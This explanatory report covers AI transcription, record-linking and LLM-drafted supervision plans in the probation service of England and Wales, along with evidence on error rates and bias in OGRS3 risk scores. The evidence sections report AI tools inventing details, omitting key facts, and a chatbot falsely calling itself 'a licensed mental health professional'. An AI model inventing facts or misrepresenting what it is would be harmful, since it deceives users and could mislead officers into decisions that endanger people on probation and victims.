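Officers used to write contact notes from their recollection of a meeting. Since Justice Transcribe reached all probation officers in February and March 2026, according to Scottish Legal News, many notes have started as software-generated summaries of recordings. A planning system would therefore read text written by other software, and could add its own mistakes to any already there.

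The closest published study comes from social work. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that researches AI and society, consulted 39 social workers with experience of transcription tools across 17 local authorities. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the February 2026 results. One social worker said that a tool had recorded suicidal thoughts when the client had "at no point" mentioned any. That worker caught the error, but others missed errors that put wrong names and a conversation about somebody's cat on a child's file.

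Many of the same people were very pleased with the tools. One said that AI had halved their workload, and some thought it captured details they would otherwise have forgotten. In *Scribe and prejudice*, Parker (2026), one of the institute's directors, adds that some social workers checked the output for a few minutes while others spent hours on it. Parker also accepts that the tools, used responsibly, may produce notes as good as or better than those of an overstretched social worker. The same comparison is right for probation, because an officer who writes up six meetings at the end of the day will also forget things and mix people up.

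The study wasn't designed to measure an error rate, and its sample of 39 people was too small to give a reliable one. Local authorities have no detailed comparisons of the tools' accuracy, Parker writes, although 85 authorities were using the same tool in 2025. The study's findings come from another profession and several commercial products, so they don't transfer directly to Justice Transcribe. But the work is similar, because in both professions someone talks to a person about difficult subjects and then writes an official record. *Scribe and Prejudice*, Rowley's notice for the Probation Institute, finds "many resonances with probation" in the study.

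Ireland's Courts Service tested a transcription system on recordings from courthouses around the country, partly out of concern about strong accents and local expressions. Staff checked more than 30,000 words by hand and found 585 errors, according to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026). The service gives the word error rate as 2.2%, although the counts work out to slightly under 2%. Poor audio caused far more problems than accents did.

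A word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. At 150 words a minute, a half-hour supervision meeting contains about 4,500 words, so a rate of 2% would mean around 90 errors. Most would be harmless, but "I did go to the flat" and "I didn't go to the flat" differ by a single word, and mistaking one for the other counts as one error, the same as misspelling a street name.

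The rate also covers only the transcript. A summary can omit the most important sentence even if the transcript is accurate. To test a summary, someone has to listen to the recording and check what the summary omits, changes or adds. Usage counts for Justice Transcribe don't measure these errors. According to the Ministry of Justice, the tool's entry under the government's algorithmic transparency standard was still being prepared in September 2026.

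Accents may matter more in probation than in the Irish test. In *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley examined speech recognition using interviews with speakers of Punjabi English in Bradford. They describe its performance in police settings as underexplored. Supervision meetings can also take place by phone or in a noisy office, so a recording may combine poor sound with an unfamiliar accent.

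A transcript is much harder to check once the recording has been deleted. Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* reports a warning from the legal charity JUSTICE about evidence in the family courts. JUSTICE said that some transcription tools used by social workers delete audio within 30 days as standard, and that some fill in gaps left by silence or poor sound. In probation, a disputed line in a transcript might not matter until a recall hearing months later. Keeping every recording would settle more of these disputes, but it would also create a very large archive of private conversations.

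Inagaki (2026) says in *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* that many American probation and parole officers already use general-purpose AI, outside official tools, to write up notes, and that the resulting errors often go undetected. Inagaki writes for Recidiviz, which sells an alternative, so these claims need independent support. If they are correct, an agency could have machine-written text throughout its files without knowing which entries contain it.

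Reports from other agencies may change in the same way. An independent review of the criminal courts in England and Wales has recommended that police and prosecutors use AI to summarise case files. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues say this could affect how much information reaches probation. A draft plan might then be based on a summary of a summary of the original witness statement.

### Joining records about the same person

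A planning system can use a drug clinic's report only if it can match the report to the right person. Agencies give the same person different reference numbers, so software often has to compare names, dates of birth and addresses. The software can miss a match and leave useful information out of the plan, or make a false match and include information about someone else.

Matching records by surname and date of birth produces false matches more often than one might expect. Suppose a clinic sends a report about a man whose surname is shared by 1 person in 100, and the software looks for him among 240,000 people under supervision. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 40 years, there are about 14,600 possible dates. The expected number of other people with his surname and date of birth is 240,000 × 1/100 × 1/14,600, or about 0.16, so the software would find someone else who matches for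 roughly one such report in six. With a surname shared by 1 person in 10,000, the figure falls to about one in 600.

Adding a first name and an address helps, but people on probation move often, use nicknames and sometimes give false details. More careful software therefore gives more weight to agreement on a rare surname than on a common one, and counts a different address only slightly against a match. Someone must then choose how much evidence is enough. A lower threshold catches more true matches but also lets in more false ones. When a plan could restrict where someone lives, it makes sense to send uncertain matches to a human reviewer and keep them out of the draft until the reviewer has decided.

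Justice ID, the planned single identity, should reduce these errors by giving agencies a common reference. Fingerprints could link that reference to the right person even when names differ, but they won't help much with a housing association or clinic that has no fingerprints to compare. If the co-defendant error that prisoners described to Statewatch came from an assessor typing one man's details into another's file, a better identity system would not have prevented it and would have spread it to more agencies faster.

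### Reuse, and the case for leaving data out

Joining records makes information that someone gave for one purpose available for others. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues call this function creep and give policing and immigration enforcement as examples. A man might say in an online check-in that he has started drinking again and wants help. His message could support a change of treatment, a stricter curfew or a recall to prison.

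Sobanan Narenthiran, a former prisoner who now helps run a social enterprise, told Statewatch that other prisoners had warned him about talking too freely in an OASys assessment, since "vulnerable honesty can lead to penalisation". If people respond by saying less, reusing what they disclose damages the records as well as their relationship with their officer. The service would learn about fewer relapses and draft its plans from a more flattering, less accurate account.

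Electronic tagging already links probation supervision closely to criminal investigation. In 19 police force areas, a pilot required people on probation for acquisitive offences, such as theft and burglary, to wear GPS tags. Software compares their movements with the places where police have recorded crimes, and staff review the matches and prepare maps and other evidence for the police. The Ministry of Justice is now extending the scheme. Detecting crime was one of its original purposes, so this use of the data isn't function creep. The risk for planning is that a drafting system might take an unreviewed match as a sign of renewed offending. A match shows only that the tag was near a crime scene, which could be next door to the person's home.

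One answer is to give the system less information. It may need the time of someone's Tuesday clinic appointments, so that nobody books unpaid work then, but not what they tell the doctor. It could receive confirmed curfew violations without the person's full location history. Details about victims and relatives need particular caution, because those people haven't been sentenced and a draft plan may be shown to the person on probation.

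Removing every allegation from the records would make them look cleaner but would make some plans less safe, because important warnings often come from unproven material. If a partner has called the police three times and none of the calls led to a charge, those calls may still be the best available evidence that she is in danger. Inspectors already criticise officers for missing patterns like this.

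Allegations that someone poses a danger to a particular person should therefore stay in, with their source, date and outcome, and be marked as unproven if they are. There is a much stronger case for excluding information that wouldn't change the plan, such as an old diagnosis with no bearing on current treatment, and labels that no one can trace to any evidence. If a gang label has no source, an officer can't check it and the person on probation has no specific claim to answer.

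## How records become a draft plan

AI-written supervision plans are still only a proposal in England and Wales, so there is no working system to describe. The Probation Service already has two of the parts, a search tool for case notes and formulas for risk scores. In the United States, Recidiviz's product page *Case Planning* describes software that writes an action plan from what a person says in an interview. Tools that summarise medical records and police interviews give some idea of how the missing parts would work and what could go wrong.

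| Step | What the software does | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Select and date the records | Picks the entries that matter for this sentence and works out when each event happened | Inferred from research on hospital records |
| Retrieve passages | Finds notes on a subject, such as alcohol | In use in nDelius, for officers' own searches |
| Calculate or import a risk score | Applies a formula to coded facts | In use in England and Wales |
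| List needs and strengths | Sorts the findings into problems to work on and things that help | American supplier's product, from an interview; inferred for a full case record |
| Match services and legal requirements | Looks up local services and copies the terms of the order or licence | American supplier's product for services; inferred for legal terms |
| Write the draft | Produces the text, with links to its sources | American supplier's product, with links to the interview; inferred for a full case record |
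| Update the draft | Revises the plan after each contact | American supplier's product |

### Finding and dating the right passages

A case record can run to hundreds of contact notes, and a developer has to set rules for which ones the software may use. It might be limited to notes from the current sentence, or also use older ones that mention violence. The software then has to work out when things happened. *CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with hospital discharge summaries for people with a mental health diagnosis. The system starts from the dates of birth, admission and discharge, and gives every event one of four labels: an exact date, an approximate date, "before admission" or "indeterminate". Only a date written in the text counts as exact. A probation version could start from the dates of sentence and release, and would label "started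 drinking a couple of weeks after he got out" as approximate.

Next comes retrieval. The Ministry of Justice's *nDelius Contact Log Semantic Search*, a transparency record from October 2025, explains how the existing search tool works. A language model turns each note into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the officer's search words. The software then compares the two lists, *a* and *b*, using cosine similarity:

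similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for the lists' overall size. The closer the score is to 1, the closer the meanings should be. The tool returns notes that score above a set threshold, along with any that contain the exact words.

Probation staff labelled a set of notes so that the Ministry of Justice could test the tool on five common search terms: accommodation, domestic abuse, police, safeguarding, and alcohol or drugs. Combining the two kinds of search worked better than the alternatives, but performance varied by search term. The ministry gives no scores for each term, and no outside body had tested the tool, so it is unclear how many notes about domestic abuse the tool misses.

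Missed notes are less serious in a search tool than they would be in a planning system. An officer who gets poor search results can try other words or read the whole log. In a planning system, the software would choose the search terms and pass the results straight to the LLM, and the finished plan would not show that a note had been missed. Current models can take in very long texts, so developers could avoid the threshold by giving the LLM the entire record, but the LLM can still leave out parts of it.

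### How one wrong entry changes a risk score

A planning system should import its risk score from an established formula and not ask the LLM for one. A common type of formula, logistic regression, first adds up the recorded facts, each multiplied by a weight:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here b₀ is a starting value, each x is a fact (1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't, for instance) and each b is the weight for that fact. The total, z, is the log-odds of reoffending. The formula then converts it into a probability between 0 and 1:

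p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where e is about 2.718.

In an invented example, Daniel is 34, has just left prison on licence and lives with his partner, Leanne. The formula, whose weights are also invented, starts at −2.0, adds 0.9 for his previous convictions and 0.3 for recent drug use, and subtracts 0.4 for his age. His log-odds are therefore −1.2, a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e¹·²), or about 23%.

Daniel's record also contains an outdated entry, "no stable housing", from when he was sleeping on friends' sofas. The entry adds 0.5, which raises his log-odds to −0.7 and his probability to about 33%. If the service supervises people more closely once they score 30% or more, that error moves him into closer supervision, where he has more appointments to keep and so more chances to miss one.

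The same mistake would matter much less for some other people. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 1.65, but someone with a correct score of 4.7% would go up only to 7.6%, well below the cut-off. The error changes the level of supervision for people whose correct score is between about 21% and 30%. An agency with limited time for checking would therefore do well to concentrate on people just above the cut-off. Software could help by recalculating the score without each entry in turn and showing the officer any single entry that changes the level of supervision.

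Real formulas have different weights and cut-offs, but the OASys predictors also use accommodation, so the same mistake could affect a real score.

### From a list of needs to a written plan

The next step is to list what the person needs and what is already going well. Recidiviz's software draws this list from the interview, which covers subjects such as housing, work, health, family and education. According to Recidiviz's *April Product Updates*, people in prison can now complete the assessment on a tablet. The software then suggests plan entries, immediate priorities and topics for conversation, arranged to fit the fields staff already fill in. Recidiviz's *Beyond the Buzz* names Arizona as an early pilot state. The company presents the product as an addition to formal risk assessments, which agencies would keep.

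The software also has to find services that can meet those needs. Knight (2026) explains in *May Product Updates* that each section of a Recidiviz plan has a list of suggested providers, with addresses, telephone numbers and distances. The software selects them by need and location, and staff can remove suggestions or add others. A separate directory is sensible because the LLM doesn't have to supply names from memory. Somebody must still keep the directory up to date, and even a correct entry may not show that a clinic has a six-month waiting list or refuses people with certain convictions.

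A draft plan needs to reproduce legal requirements exactly. Software could copy the conditions directly from the order or licence and lock the wording, so that the LLM can't paraphrase "must not enter" as "should avoid". The software would also need current national rules on matters such as minimum contact. HMPPS keeps its policies and practice guidance on its EQuiP platform, and McClory-Tiarks and colleagues cite inspectors who noted a move towards AI-based search there. In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, a study of the risks of LLMs in policing, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) warn that similar tools for police policy may draw on outdated guidance.

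The LLM then receives the passages, score, needs, services and legal terms, along with instructions about the format, and writes the draft. Recidiviz says its plans cite people's own words from the interview. Links to the source text would be even more important in a system that read whole case records. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* points out that a summary of years of records is often a clinician's first introduction to a patient, so the clinician has no memory of the case to check it against. An officer taking over a case from a colleague would be in the same position.

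In the invented case, six notes record that Leanne came with Daniel to an appointment or reminded him about one. A seventh, added nine days ago, records that police went to the flat after a neighbour heard shouting, found "the female occupant" upset and took no further action. The software searches for "domestic abuse". The seventh note contains neither word, scores just below the threshold and never reaches the LLM. The draft therefore describes Daniel's partner as a source of support who will help him keep his appointments, and links to the six notes.

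All six links work, and the notes support the sentence. But the plan relies on Leanne to help supervise Daniel, who may be endangering her. Daniel's closer supervision doesn't make up for this, because it results from an error about his housing, and his officer has no reason to ask about Leanne.

The last step is updating the plan. Recidiviz's *Case Planning Assistant* generates notes from live meetings to keep the plan current. If software rewrote the whole plan each time, the wording of a restriction could change even though nothing had happened to justify it. Proposing individual changes, each with the new fact behind it, would be safer. Developers would also have to stop the software from treating its own drafts as evidence. Otherwise, the next search of Daniel's record might find "partner is a source of support" in the old plan and count it as a seventh favourable note.

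### Rules, rankings and generated text

Developers could build a planning system in three ways. They could write fixed rules for what follows from each fact, such as weekly appointments for anyone at high risk of serious harm. They could use a statistical model to rank the available options based on the results of past cases. Or they could use an LLM to write the plan from the notes.

| | Fixed rules | Statistical ranking | LLM |
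|---|---|---|---|
| What it can use | Coded facts | Coded facts and past outcomes | Almost any text |
| What it might produce for Daniel | Closer supervision, because 33% is above the cut-off | Drug programmes, in order of how often similar people completed them | A full plan that names Leanne as a support |
| Same answer for the same input | Yes | Yes, until someone retrains it | Not always |
| Typical failure | No rule fits the person's circumstances | Past decisions distort the ranking | Something is missing or made up, in convincing prose |

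Rules are the easiest design to check and challenge, because anyone can read them. They are also the most rigid, and are unlikely to cover a man whose only drug clinic is open while he is at work. Statistical ranking needs good data on many past cases, so it has little basis for ranking a programme that opened last month. An LLM can take the clinic's hours and the man's shifts into account if somebody has mentioned them in a note, but its reasoning is much harder to inspect.

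The best choice is probably to combine rules for legal terms and minimum contact, an established formula for the score, and an LLM for reading notes and drafting prose. Errors could still pass between these parts. For example, the LLM might write a persuasive explanation for a score that came from a wrong entry.

### Errors that drafting adds

An LLM can write a faulty plan even from a perfect record. Hertfordshire police found a similar error during their trial of AI-written witness statements. The tool wrote "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although Calder and colleagues report that nobody had described the woman in the interview. Witness statements often include a description, so the invented one looked normal. Supervision plans also have standard contents, and an LLM filling in an empty box for "strengths" may write that someone is motivated to change, with no basis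 in the record.

Information invented by AI can be difficult to trace afterwards. The police intelligence behind a 2025 decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a game included incorrect information about a match between the club and West Ham. The chief constable of West Midlands Police initially understood that the information came from a Google search, but later attributed the error to Microsoft Copilot.

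Omissions can occur during drafting as well as retrieval. Calder and colleagues note that an LLM's safety filters may remove swearing from a transcript or summary. In a probation record, this could make a frightening threat read like a mild disagreement.

An LLM can also report nearly everything that happened and still get much of the order wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared 11 LLMs on 52 discharge summaries, using an automated judge calibrated against human experts. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, scored 4.98 out of 5 for completeness and 4.98 for keeping the meaning of each event, but only 2.67 for dating events correctly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 4.83 for dates.

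Doubts can disappear in the same way. "Neighbour thinks he may be using again" becomes "current drug use", and later sentences treat it as a fact. *Latent Feature Mining for Predictive Model Enhancement with Large Language Models* (Li, Shi and Ward, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of an LLM reasoning about what support someone on probation needs. The LLM infers low socioeconomic status from the person's unstable work and limited education. It infers a lack of positive social support because the person is single, has a drug problem and lives in a high-crime area, although nobody has asked whether the person has close friends. It then recommends education, drug treatment and community service, the last partly because the person is single.

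That example also shows the problem with generic goals. In *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 16 peer specialists, who draw on their own experience of mental health problems to support others, and 10 people who use their services. Participants said generic LLM suggestions often did not fit local circumstances and culture. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* found that human-written summaries were notably better than AI ones at describing patients as people, and more often correct. Both studies come from healthcare, but probation plans depend at least as much on what a person cares about. "Engage with substance misuse services and maintain stable accommodation" could appear in thousands of plans. If Daniel sees his daughter every Saturday, a plan that protects those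 visits may give him a better reason to cooperate.

An LLM may also recommend a service that closed years ago, is in another county or never existed. A directory of services should prevent most of these errors, and there is some evidence that LLMs can help staff understand complicated services. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot for American caseworkers who advise people on public benefits. The chatbot improved their accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the most difficult cases. Benefit rules are written down and questions about them have correct answers, so the trial supports using an LLM to look up what someone is entitled to, but it is much weaker evidence for letting an LLM choose someone's treatment.

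### Why a prediction doesn't choose a plan

A risk score gives a single probability, but to choose between two plans, an officer needs to know how likely the person would be to reoffend under each of them:

effect of plan A compared with plan B = P(reoffending if given A) − P(reoffending if given B)

Only one of these outcomes will ever happen, so no case record contains both. Even a perfectly calibrated score doesn't give the difference between them.

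Some of the strongest predictors, such as Daniel's number of previous convictions, are no use as goals because nobody can change them. Housing can change, but its weight of 0.5 in the formula doesn't mean that finding someone a home would reduce their log-odds by 0.5. People without stable housing may also have less money, worse health and fewer relatives to help them, and a tenancy wouldn't solve all of those problems.

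Past results can even make a good programme look harmful. Suppose that a programme cuts reconviction by 10 percentage points for everyone who takes it, and that officers mostly send higher-risk people to it. These invented figures cover 200 people:

| Group | On the programme | Not on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk (100 people) | 80 people, 50% reconvicted | 20 people, 60% reconvicted |
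| Lower risk (100 people) | 20 people, 10% reconvicted | 80 people, 20% reconvicted |
| Everyone | 42% reconvicted | 28% reconvicted |

A model that compared only the totals would estimate that the programme raised reconviction by 14 points, and would rank it last. The model could correct for this if the records showed each person's risk accurately. But officers also choose programmes for reasons they may not record, such as how keen someone seemed in a meeting, and no model can fully adjust for unrecorded reasons.

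Li and colleagues' work comes close to recommending parts of a plan. They used data from a state-wide American programme that diverts people from prison. An LLM inferred the support each person was likely to need, and a statistical model used those inferences to predict how the person would get on in the programme. The researchers had no record of people's actual needs to check the inferences against, so they tested whether adding them improved the predictions, and they report that it did. They regard this as strong evidence that the inferred needs are meaningful. It may well be, but "needs drug treatment" could improve a prediction simply by identifying people who are likely to struggle, even if the treatment on offer were useless.

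The most reliable way to measure a plan's effect is to assign people at random to one of two acceptable options. This is easiest to justify when officers are unsure which is better. Where random assignment isn't possible, researchers can compare areas that introduce a programme at different times, but they then have to rule out other changes in the same period as the cause of any difference.

### What tests of generated text have found

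Neither the Ministry of Justice nor Recidiviz appears to have published an error rate for AI-written probation documents. Inagaki explains how Recidiviz classifies errors but doesn't say how often they occur. The nearest evidence from criminal justice is the evaluation of the Hertfordshire tool, which relied on interviews with users and others involved, and compared statements written by people with statements from the tool. The two sets of statements came from different cases, so the comparison can't show whether a person or the tool would record the same interview more accurately.

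Social work has a similar gap, because the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews didn't measure error rates. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the institute describing current approaches to ethics and evaluation as "limited and light-touch".

Health researchers have done much more testing, and they have often found more omissions than inventions. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-generated summaries of patients' charts in which clinicians found 46 omissions and five inventions. In the paper's own test, Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised 25 hospital stays, and separate software used two methods, one of them new, to pick out statements that the summaries appeared to have missed. Two doctors reviewed each method's ten highest-ranked candidates for each summary, without knowing which method had selected them.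 Among the new method's candidates, at least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 important omissions per summary.

That average would have been lower if both doctors had needed to agree, but it could have been higher if they had looked at more than ten candidates. The task is similar to summarising a probation record because the software has to condense notes by many people into a single account. The researchers' full dataset averages about 580 sentences per hospital stay. But a stay usually lasts days, while a probation record may cover years and contain unproven allegations. It is reasonable to expect omissions to be the larger problem in probation too, but not to apply the figure of 5.6 there.

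Published omission rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *CARE* (2026) gives a range from 3–4% in controlled settings to 47% in tests on whole medical visits. The lower figure matches a study by Asgari and colleagues, described in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found an omission rate of 3.45% and an invention rate of 1.47%. The higher figure is the share of summaries with at least one omission. Both figures could reflect the same rate per sentence. If each of 18 sentences independently has a 3.45% chance of being left out, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.9655¹⁸, or 47%.

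The 47% comes from *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 100 visits. Lin and colleagues report that 42% of the GPT-4 summaries also contained invented information. On average, the errors had a low potential for harm. That average is less reassuring in probation, where most mistakes in a plan may be trivial but one may concern a violent partner.

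The information that matters most for planning may also be the hardest to capture. *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (2025) tested open-source LLMs on 100 summaries of hospital discharge reports. The best result for reasons for admission was 83%, while the worst for follow-up actions was 29%. A supervision plan consists largely of follow-up actions. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) examined chatbots' answers to questions about mental health. Among 163 answers about crises and suicide, 36.2% omitted something important and 4.3% contained invented information. The omission rate for administrative and legal questions was 6.1%. These chatbots were answering questions, not reading case records, so the percentages don't transfer, but the pattern is a reason to test urgent cases separately.

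Recommending what to do seems harder for LLMs than summarising what happened. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested LLMs on treatment decisions for strokes. LLMs working alone had an average invention rate of 33.6% and an omission rate of 38.5%. A framework that divided the work between several AI agents reduced these to 20.6% and 24.5%. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* reviewed 11 studies of LLMs in dementia care and found that ratings were lowest for diagnosis and choosing treatment. None of the studies followed LLM use in real care as it happened. Stroke treatment has detailed clinical guidelines, but probation officers rarely have similar guidance on what to do first, so there is little reason to expect supervision planning to be easier.

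Some results are much more favourable. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, cites research in which LLM summaries of radiology reports and clinical records were as good as those of medical experts in 45% of cases and better in 36%. Models have improved quickly, and many of these tests used systems from 2025 or earlier. But the checklist also cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, of which only two tested the software on data from another institution or population and only one analysed the risk to patients. A model that works well on one hospital's notes may do worse on another's, and probation notes differ even more from the notes used in these studies.

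### Designing a sound test of draft plans

A sound test would start with real case records and a list of what each plan must contain. Several experienced officers should write that list before they see any AI draft, because a fluent plan can make its selection of facts look natural. The officers won't always agree. Calder and colleagues observe that no single correct summary exists to use as a standard, and experts can disagree even on a narrower task. In Lin and colleagues' study, two doctors judged whether hospital summaries reflected particular sentences from the notes. Their agreement was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Testers should therefore record disagreements separately from clear errors.

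Developers should test each step separately. If a draft omits the police visit to Daniel's flat, they need to know whether the search missed the note or the LLM ignored it. They can add realistic warnings to test records, word each one in several ways, and count how many reach the LLM and how many reach the plan. Simpler checks include comparing legal terms word for word, telephoning the recommended services, and generating the same plan several times to see what changes. To detect generic goals, testers could remove the names from a batch of plans and ask officers to match each plan to its case.

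Errors should be weighted by their consequences. Inagaki criticises claims such as "98% error free" for this reason. In a plan with 50 statements, 98% accuracy means one error on average, and that error could be in the statement about Leanne. Recidiviz labels an output "BAD" if it could lead to the wrong official response, for example by reporting drug use that the person had denied. "PARTIAL" covers significant mistakes that cause trouble but don't put the person at that kind of risk, and "GOOD" allows for the small distortions found in human notes. A rating scale for plans should have a separate category for missing a danger to another person.

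Serious errors may be rare, so the test has to be large. If officers check 100 drafts and find no missed dangers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence. For the 166,853 people under supervision in the community in March 2025, a 3% rate would mean about 5,000 plans that miss a danger.

AI judges could make large tests affordable, but their findings also need checking. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a judge flagged 262 errors in 52 summaries, and human reviewers upheld only 39 of them. AI judges can also be too lenient. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) describes a chatbot that introduced itself as "a licensed mental health professional" in a response that an AI judge rated "mostly accurate".

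AI drafts are most fairly compared with plans that officers write from the same records. HMPPS found significant failings in 38% of the risk management plans it audited in 2023-24, so an AI draft could contain errors and still be an improvement. The comparison should include how long officers spend correcting the drafts, whether they find the serious errors, and whether error rates differ between groups of people.

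If the drafts pass, an agency could introduce them gradually, as Recidiviz does with its meeting notes, according to Inagaki. Recidiviz starts with one or two officers and no more than 20 meetings a week, and its staff review every output within two business days. Later stages allow more meetings and less human review, but the software goes back a stage if there is a sustained rise in errors. The agency could then randomly assign some offices to use AI drafts and compare their recalls, reoffending and harm to victims with those in the other offices.

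## Bias against groups of people on probation

A planning system could make few errors overall and still treat some groups worse than others. It might recommend more supervision than one group's behaviour justifies, or less help than another group needs. Correcting false entries in the records wouldn't solve this, because accurate records can still cover some people's behaviour far more thoroughly than others'.

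### Unequal enforcement and the feedback loop

Crime records show what police found, and police look harder in some places than in others. Melissa Hamilton and Pamela Ugwudike, two legal scholars quoted by Statewatch, argue that racially biased policing can spread through the data behind OASys and bias its predictions. Sobanan Narenthiran, the former prisoner, told Statewatch that if police stop, search, arrest and charge Black people more often, those people may appear "higher risk" without posing any greater risk. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues make a similar point about deprived areas, where people have more contact with the police.

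Probation officers can unintentionally add to the imbalance. An officer who sees someone every week will probably notice more breaches than one who sees someone every month, even if the two people on probation behave identically.

An invented example shows how this bias can get worse over time. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, and 300 in each group break a rule during the year. Officers detect 40% of the rule-breaking in Group A and 60% in Group B, so they record 120 and 180 breaches. A model trained on those records estimates the risk at 12% for Group A and 18% for Group B, and recommends closer contact with Group B. Officers follow the recommendation, which leaves them less time for Group A.

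| Year | Group A: detected | Group A: recorded breaches | Group B: detected | Group B: recorded breaches | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 120 | 60% | 180 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 35% | 105 | 70% | 210 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 30% | 90 | 80% | 240 | 2.7 |

By the third year Group B appears to break the rules almost three times as often, although 300 people in each group still break them every year. Checking the model against the records wouldn't reveal the mistake, and the second year's figures would even suggest that the model had been too lenient with Group B.

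Closer contact may also prevent some rule-breaking, but recorded breaches could still rise. If it cut the number of people breaking rules in Group B from 300 to 270, officers who detected 70% of them would record 189 breaches, up from 180.

The strength of the feedback loop depends on what the model predicts. Officers find curfew violations largely by monitoring people, so more monitoring leads to more recorded violations. Stabbings usually come to light because someone needs hospital treatment, so extra probation appointments would have much less effect on the number recorded.

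In *Ethnic disparities in recall on licence*, Lymperopoulou (2026) linked court, prison and probation records for 99,438 people on licence between 2018 and 2021. Each additional licence condition was associated with 12% higher odds of recall, after adjustment for age, gender, offence, sentence length, recent prison sentences and type of condition. A feedback loop would produce that pattern, but people with more conditions may also have been more dangerous, and the analysis didn't include probation's own risk classifications.

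Some ethnic minorities were more likely than white British people to be recalled, and others were less likely. Officers recalled 35.5% of white British people, 29.7% of black Caribbean people, 25.8% of black African people and 24.3% of Pakistani people. After the adjustments, the odds of recall were still 8% lower for black Caribbean people than for white British people, and 30% lower for Pakistani people. The odds were higher for people of white and black Caribbean ethnicity (13%), white Irish people (21%) and Gypsy, Irish Traveller and Romany people (39%). A model trained on recalls would therefore not rate every minority as a higher risk.

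Lower recall rates could mean that officers treat most minority groups fairly, or even leniently. Rates could also be lower if courts had imprisoned people from those groups for less serious behaviour, since they would then pose less risk when released on licence. Lymperopoulou plans to separate recalls for new offences from recalls for breaking conditions, where officers have more discretion.

### How accurate the OASys scores are for each group

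In *Revalidation* (2024), Ministry of Justice analysts Craik, Han and colleagues tested the official risk formulas on 81,258 people who began supervision in the community in the second half of 2018. They counted reoffending within two years that led to a conviction or caution. They assessed calibration, which is how closely the predicted rate matches the actual rate, and discrimination, which is how well the scores rank people. They measured discrimination with a C-index, the probability that someone who reoffended had a higher score than someone who didn't, or who did so later. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

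The version of the Offender Group Reconviction Scale then in use, OGRS3, predicted that 50.3% of people would reoffend, and 46.5% did. The analysts rated it well calibrated, with good discrimination. They also tested a separate formula for serious non-sexual violence, such as murder and grievous bodily harm. The technical appendix to the Ministry of Justice's *Revalidation* (2024) breaks down the results. In this table, a plus sign means that OGRS3 predicted too much reoffending:

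| Group | Actual reoffending | OGRS3 error, in percentage points | OGRS3 C-index | Serious violence: predicted | Serious violence: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 46.5% | +3.82 | 0.736 | 1.63% | 1.68% |
| White | 48.9% | +3.90 | 0.732 | 1.74% | 1.64% |
| Black | 49.0% | +2.73 | 0.708 | 1.70% | 2.66% |
| Asian | 39.8% | +3.55 | 0.735 | 1.22% | 1.47% |
| Mixed | 53.5% | +3.73 | 0.714 | 2.08% | 3.30% |
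| Women | 40.5% | +5.57 | 0.773 | 0.85% | 0.57% |
| Men | 47.4% | +3.55 | 0.730 | 1.75% | 1.85% |
| Aged 18–20 | 52.7% | +2.46 | 0.677 | 2.60% | 3.44% |
| Aged 25–29 | 49.5% | +6.08 | 0.715 | 2.03% | 2.08% |
| Aged 50–59 | 30.9% | −2.04 | 0.765 | 0.61% | 0.67% |
| Aged 60 and over | 16.4% | +1.32 | 0.754 | 0.19% | 0.15% |

OGRS3 ranks Black people's risk of reoffending slightly less accurately than white people's. Given one person who reoffended and one who didn't, it scores the reoffender as higher risk about 71 times in 100 if both are Black and 73 times if both are white. An older official evaluation quoted by Statewatch also found lower accuracy for Black and Mixed groups. OGRS3 ranks people aged 18 to 20 least accurately, perhaps because they have had less time to build up a criminal record, which the formula uses.

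OGRS3 ranks women by their risk of reoffending more accurately than it ranks men, but it overestimates women's reoffending by more than men's. Using the same cut-off for both sexes would therefore place more women under closer supervision than their reoffending justifies.

The largest ethnic differences are in serious violence. The formula predicted almost the same rate for Black and white people, 1.70% and 1.74%, but the recorded rates were 2.66% and 1.64%. It therefore underestimated recorded violence by Black people, where many critics would expect it to overestimate. The analysts could count only proven offences, so they can't tell how much of the gap comes from behaviour and how much from decisions about whom to arrest, charge and convict.

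For people with a full OASys assessment, adding the officer's answers raised the formula's score for ranking people by risk of serious violence from 0.686 to 0.713 for Black people, from 0.696 to 0.751 for people of Mixed ethnicity, and from 0.733 to 0.741 for white people. The formula still underestimated the rate of serious violence by 1.47 percentage points for Black people and 1.61 for people of Mixed ethnicity.

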